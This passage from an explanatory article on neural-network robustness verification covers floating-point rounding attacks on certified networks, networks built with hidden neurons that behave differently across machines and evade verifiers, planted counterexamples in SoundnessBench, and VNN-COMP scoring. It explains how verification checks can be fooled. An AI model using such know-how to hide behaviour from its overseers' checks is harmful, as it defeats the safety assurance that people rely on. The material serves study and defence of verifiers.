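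Most of these networks are tiny compared with deployed models. VGG16 is a real ImageNet classifier, but it dates from 2014. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about one trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and about 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer.

In the safeNLP benchmark, a fixed language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters labels the vector. One task is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks the classifier on a box around the vectors of several rephrasings of a sentence, and α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances in 2025. The proofs cover only the classifier, so they don't guarantee that Sentence-BERT will place a new rephrasing inside the box.

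## How can a certificate be wrong or misread?

A certificate is wrong if the certified ball contains an input that changes the prediction of the network in use. Rounding errors or bugs in the verifier can cause this. Correct certificates can also mislead, most often when people use them to compare two networks.

### Rounding errors

Verification theory treats a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Networks often run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. In this format 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when a computer works from left to right, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Goodfellow raised finite precision as an objection to CLEVER, but it also affects certified bounds. Rounding can make the verifier's bound incorrect, and even a correct bound for the real-valued network may not hold for the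 network as the computer runs it.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this to attack MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on the commercial optimisation solver Gurobi. Their attack works as follows:

1. Darken an image in ever smaller steps until the verifier can only just prove it robust.
2. Use the verifier to find the input in the ball with the smallest margin, which is barely above zero.
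3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to small patches of this input, stay inside the ball, and keep the changes that lower the computed margin.

They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, a machine learning library. In 82 of the 320 combinations of image and method, they found an adversarial example inside a ball that MIPVerify had certified. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with the largest rounding errors of the five, accounted for 32 of the 82.

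Jia and Rinard chose darkened images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so the experiment doesn't show how often certificates for ordinary images are wrong. Looser bounds also leave room for rounding error. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bound became negative long before the true margin came close to zero.

An attacker who can design the network can get around this protection. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron that, over the real numbers, never becomes active. CROWN proves this and certifies the network, but the neuron is so close to activating that rounding errors can activate it and change the prediction. Verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 does not guarantee that such problems are avoided. Requiring the bound to exceed a small threshold doesn't guarantee it either, because a network can multiply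 its rounding errors by ten million before the last layer.

### Networks that change with the machine

A network can be built to behave well on one machine and badly on another. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, added hidden neurons to an MNIST classifier that detect how a computer carries out a sum. One neuron adds 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it again. In single precision, this order gives 512. If the computer starts with 2²⁴, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Whether the network classifies images correctly depends on which result it gets.

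With an easier version of this trick, the same network on the same graphics processor classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten but 0.11% one at a time, because the batch size changed the order of the additions.

Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations, including versions of β-CROWN, DeepPoly and MIPVerify, on such networks. All ten missed the hidden behaviour that depended on numerical precision. Of the behaviours that depended on the order of addition, all ten detected the easiest, four detected one of intermediate difficulty, and none detected the hardest. The hardest was never triggered in the eight environments tested, but a different order of addition could still trigger it.

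Interval arithmetic alone doesn't solve this. In the sum above, every intermediate result is exact in the written order, so the computed range contains only 512, not the 0 that another order produces. Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic is reliable if it follows the same order, precision and rounding rules as the deployed program. If the order can vary, as it often does on parallel hardware, some sums can fall outside the computed range.

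An earlier attack, published by Zombori and colleagues in 2021, instead exploits numerical errors in the verifier's optimisation solver. It hides behaviour in the network that these errors cause the verifier to miss. When Szász and colleagues repeated the attack, it worked against three verifiers that use such solvers, but against none of the five tested configurations that use bound propagation without a solver.

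These attacks require someone to choose the weights maliciously, and the experiments give no evidence that ordinary training produces such networks. They matter most when a company uses a certificate to decide whether to accept a network from an outside supplier.

### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

Bugs in a verifier are hard to detect because, when it certifies a difficult case and no attack finds a counterexample, the proof may be correct or the attack may be too weak. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses networks trained to have counterexamples at known points.

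For each network, they generated 20 random inputs with random labels. For ten of these inputs, they planted a counterexample near the edge of the surrounding ball. One part of the training loss made the network misclassify each planted point, but only by a small margin, because a large one would make the point easier to find. The other part was adversarial training on all 20 inputs, which removed other counterexamples. To keep the network robust to earlier attacks, they trained it on the perturbations from the last 300 rounds together.

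Zhou and colleagues kept only the planted points that neither AutoAttack nor a multi-step attack with 1,000 random starts found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input, while the balls had radii of 0.2 and 0.5.

Three of the four verifiers they tested issued false certificates:

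- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT certified cases in two networks with average pooling, which replaces neighbouring values with their mean. Both used auto_LiRPA, which wrongly assumed that neighbouring pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps. The developers have since corrected this.
- The 2023 version of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, certified 19 of 20 false cases for two vision transformers and all ten for a tanh network. Its developers suspected the connection to Gurobi, but the exact cause remained unknown.

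The fourth verifier, PyRAT, made no false claims but could not run the transformers. No verifier made a false claim on any of the ReLU networks without average pooling or attention.

Agreement between two verifiers can be weak evidence because they may share faulty code, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did with auto_LiRPA. Marabou's error had already affected the 2023 competition, where it reported proofs for every instance of the vision transformer benchmark and no other tool had a counterexample. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that Gurobi could report that no solution existed where counterexamples were expected.

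### How VNN-COMP checks answers

The VNN-COMP organisers usually don't know the correct answers in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, the other tool's proof was wrong and that tool loses 150 points. If no tool finds a counterexample, a tool with a false proof still gets the usual 10 points. Under this scoring, a tool that guessed "proved" would gain points on average as long as fewer than one in 16 of its guesses were shown to be wrong.

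The competition results can list a property as "proved" when the tool has no mathematical proof of it. According to the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these results as high-confidence but unsound. For larger networks, NNV includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

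The organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026. Earlier editions accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted region to allow for rounding, so a counterexample could be accepted against a correct proof. The input must now satisfy the original limits exactly. If the output misses its condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't be used to penalise other tools. The 2026 competition also included 60 instances based on SoundnessBench and the 100 SAT ReLU instances, half of them satisfiable, whose correct answers are known by construction.

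### Remedies and their cost

One remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. DeepPoly uses it to cover the rounding errors in its own calculations. The certificate covers the deployed network only if the verifier also accounts for how that network computes its sums. Switching the network to Winograd convolution or a lower-precision format can invalidate the certificate. PyRAT runs on both ordinary and graphics processors, but in 2026 its developers limited their claim of floating-point soundness to ordinary processors.

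Computing with exact fractions would avoid rounding. Jia and Rinard expect this to be too slow for the many operations in a neural network, and the proof would only apply to a network that also ran in exact arithmetic. They also suggest restricting the numbers a network can use. If all activations and weights are multiples of 1/16, every correct sum of their products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the rounding error is smaller than half that step, rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256 removes it. The network would have to be trained with these restrictions, which researchers have studied less than ordinary training.

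Proof checking protects against bugs in the verifier. The verifier outputs a proof along with its answer, and a much simpler program checks the proof. In Example A with ε = 1.2, a counterexample with both neurons active would need 3 − 2x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁ ≤ 1.2. Adding twice the second inequality to the first gives 3 ≤ 2.4, which is impossible. The verifier only has to record the multipliers 1 and 2, and the checker can repeat the addition in exact fractions.

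A branch-and-bound proof needs such a record for every final case, so it can become very long. Zhou and colleagues also point out that existing proof-producing tools each work with only one particular verifier and can't check the results of most others. A checked proof still concerns the real-valued network, so it doesn't rule out the deployment problems that Szász and colleagues found.

### A small radius may come from a weak verifier

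A certified radius depends on the verifier as well as the network, because a relaxation can be loose. The simplest example has one input, x0 = 0 and the margin

g(x) = 1 − x,

for which r0 = 1 and linear relaxation is exact. The same function can also be written as

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Fast-Lin now uses (x + ε)/2 as the upper line for the first ReLU and −x/2 as the lower line for the second. The margin is at least 1 − 1.5ε, so the certified radius falls to 0.67. CROWN's rule gives the second ReLU a lower slope of 1 and certifies a radius of only 0.5, while interval arithmetic still certifies 1. The function and its true distance are the same in every case.

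In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran five verifiers with default settings on 2,500 robustness questions about MNIST networks with ReLU activations, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.012. At least one verifier proved robustness in 1,744 cases, but all five did so in only four. Three verifiers that ran on graphics processors agreed more often. At least one proved robustness in 2,180 cases, and all three did so in 895. Anyone using only one of these tools could easily have underestimated the networks' robustness.

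### Comparing two networks

A single verifier can rank two networks incorrectly if one of them is easier to verify. In Salman and colleagues' MNIST results, the order depends on how the average radius is computed. The fast bound gives a larger radius for the network with two hidden layers and certified training than for the small convolutional network with adversarial training. The best relaxation gives nearly equal radii, and the attack gives a much larger radius for the convolutional network. None of these methods gives the true distances, so the results don't establish which network is more robust.

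Certified training makes such comparisons harder because it tightens the bound as well as making the network more robust.

Salman and colleagues' exact results roughly separate the two effects. For the MNIST network with two hidden layers at ε = 0.1, certified training led adversarial training by 53 percentage points under the fast bound, but by only 20 points with the exact solver. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from easier verification. The remaining difference could be smaller than 20 points, because the solver timed out on some images for the adversarially trained network.

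Training with interval arithmetic succeeds despite its loose bounds, a result that Jovanović and colleagues called the "paradox of certified training". Training can therefore use a fast bound, while the final test uses a complete verifier.

For the 2026 competition, Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with recent certified training methods and described them as state of the art. α,β-CROWN then had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. The figures below are percentages of the test images. The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones, giving the highest share that could be both correct and robust.

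| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Undecided | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
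| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

The last column is an upper limit on the robust share, as is accuracy under a strong attack. At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but the wide network could be more robust if most of its undecided images are robust. The possible ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so these results don't prove which network is more robust in any of the three.

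A longer time limit might help, but it would require a lot more computing time. The 2,994 undecided cases alone used about 35 days at 1,000 seconds each.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers one input, one norm and one ε. It doesn't apply to another image, even one that looks almost identical, unless that image lies inside the same ball. An ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255, or about 0.031, also guarantees the same ℓ2 radius, because no single value can change by more than the ℓ2 length of the whole perturbation. It doesn't cover all ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.1, since one of these could change a single value by 0.1.

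Everyday changes usually fall outside such a ball. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can change the values along an object's edge by far more than 8/255. The MetaRoom benchmark covers camera movements by bounding how much each pixel can change, but its movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

The scale of the inputs also matters. Many programs subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of 2/255 in the original image then becomes about 8/255 in the network's input. A reader who assumes the 8/255 refers to the original image would think the certificate is four times as strong as it is. In VNN-COMP's traffic sign benchmark, ε ranges from 1 to 15, presumably on a scale from 0 to 255.

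A certificate also doesn't show that the prediction is correct. A network that gives every image the same label can be certified at any radius. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly and the verifier proves that the prediction is robust.

Average radii are often computed only over correctly classified images, which can give a better network a lower score. Suppose network A classifies 60 of 100 images correctly, each with a certified radius of 0.04. Network B matches A on these images and also classifies 30 harder ones correctly, each with a radius of 0.01. B does at least as well as A on every image, but its average radius is 0.03 instead of 0.04. Certified accuracy avoids this problem. At ε = 0.04 both networks score 60%, and at ε = 0.01 B scores 90% and A scores 60%.

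A percentage can also look better when it leaves out the images the network misclassifies. For the standard CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, certifying 62% of the correctly classified images is the same result as a certified accuracy of 35.49% of all images.

### What to report

To make a robustness result possible to interpret and compare, a report should state:

- the norm, ε and the scale on which the inputs are measured
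- the number of test images, how they were chosen, and whether misclassified or easily certified images were left out
- the verifier and its version, settings, hardware and time limit, together with the share of undecided cases
- ordinary accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under a strong attack, all on the same images and with the last two at the same ε
- whether the number is proved or estimated, and whether a proof accounts for rounding in the verifier and in the deployed network

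For an estimate such as a CLEVER score, the sampling radius, number of batches and batch size replace the verifier's settings.

For example, a report on the first network in the table of certified training results could say: "The network correctly classifies 83.54% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. α,β-CROWN proved that 66.04% of the images are both correctly classified and robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. It left 6.58% undecided after 1,000 seconds per image." The report would also need the accuracy under a named attack, the hardware, and the numerical precision of the verifier and the network.
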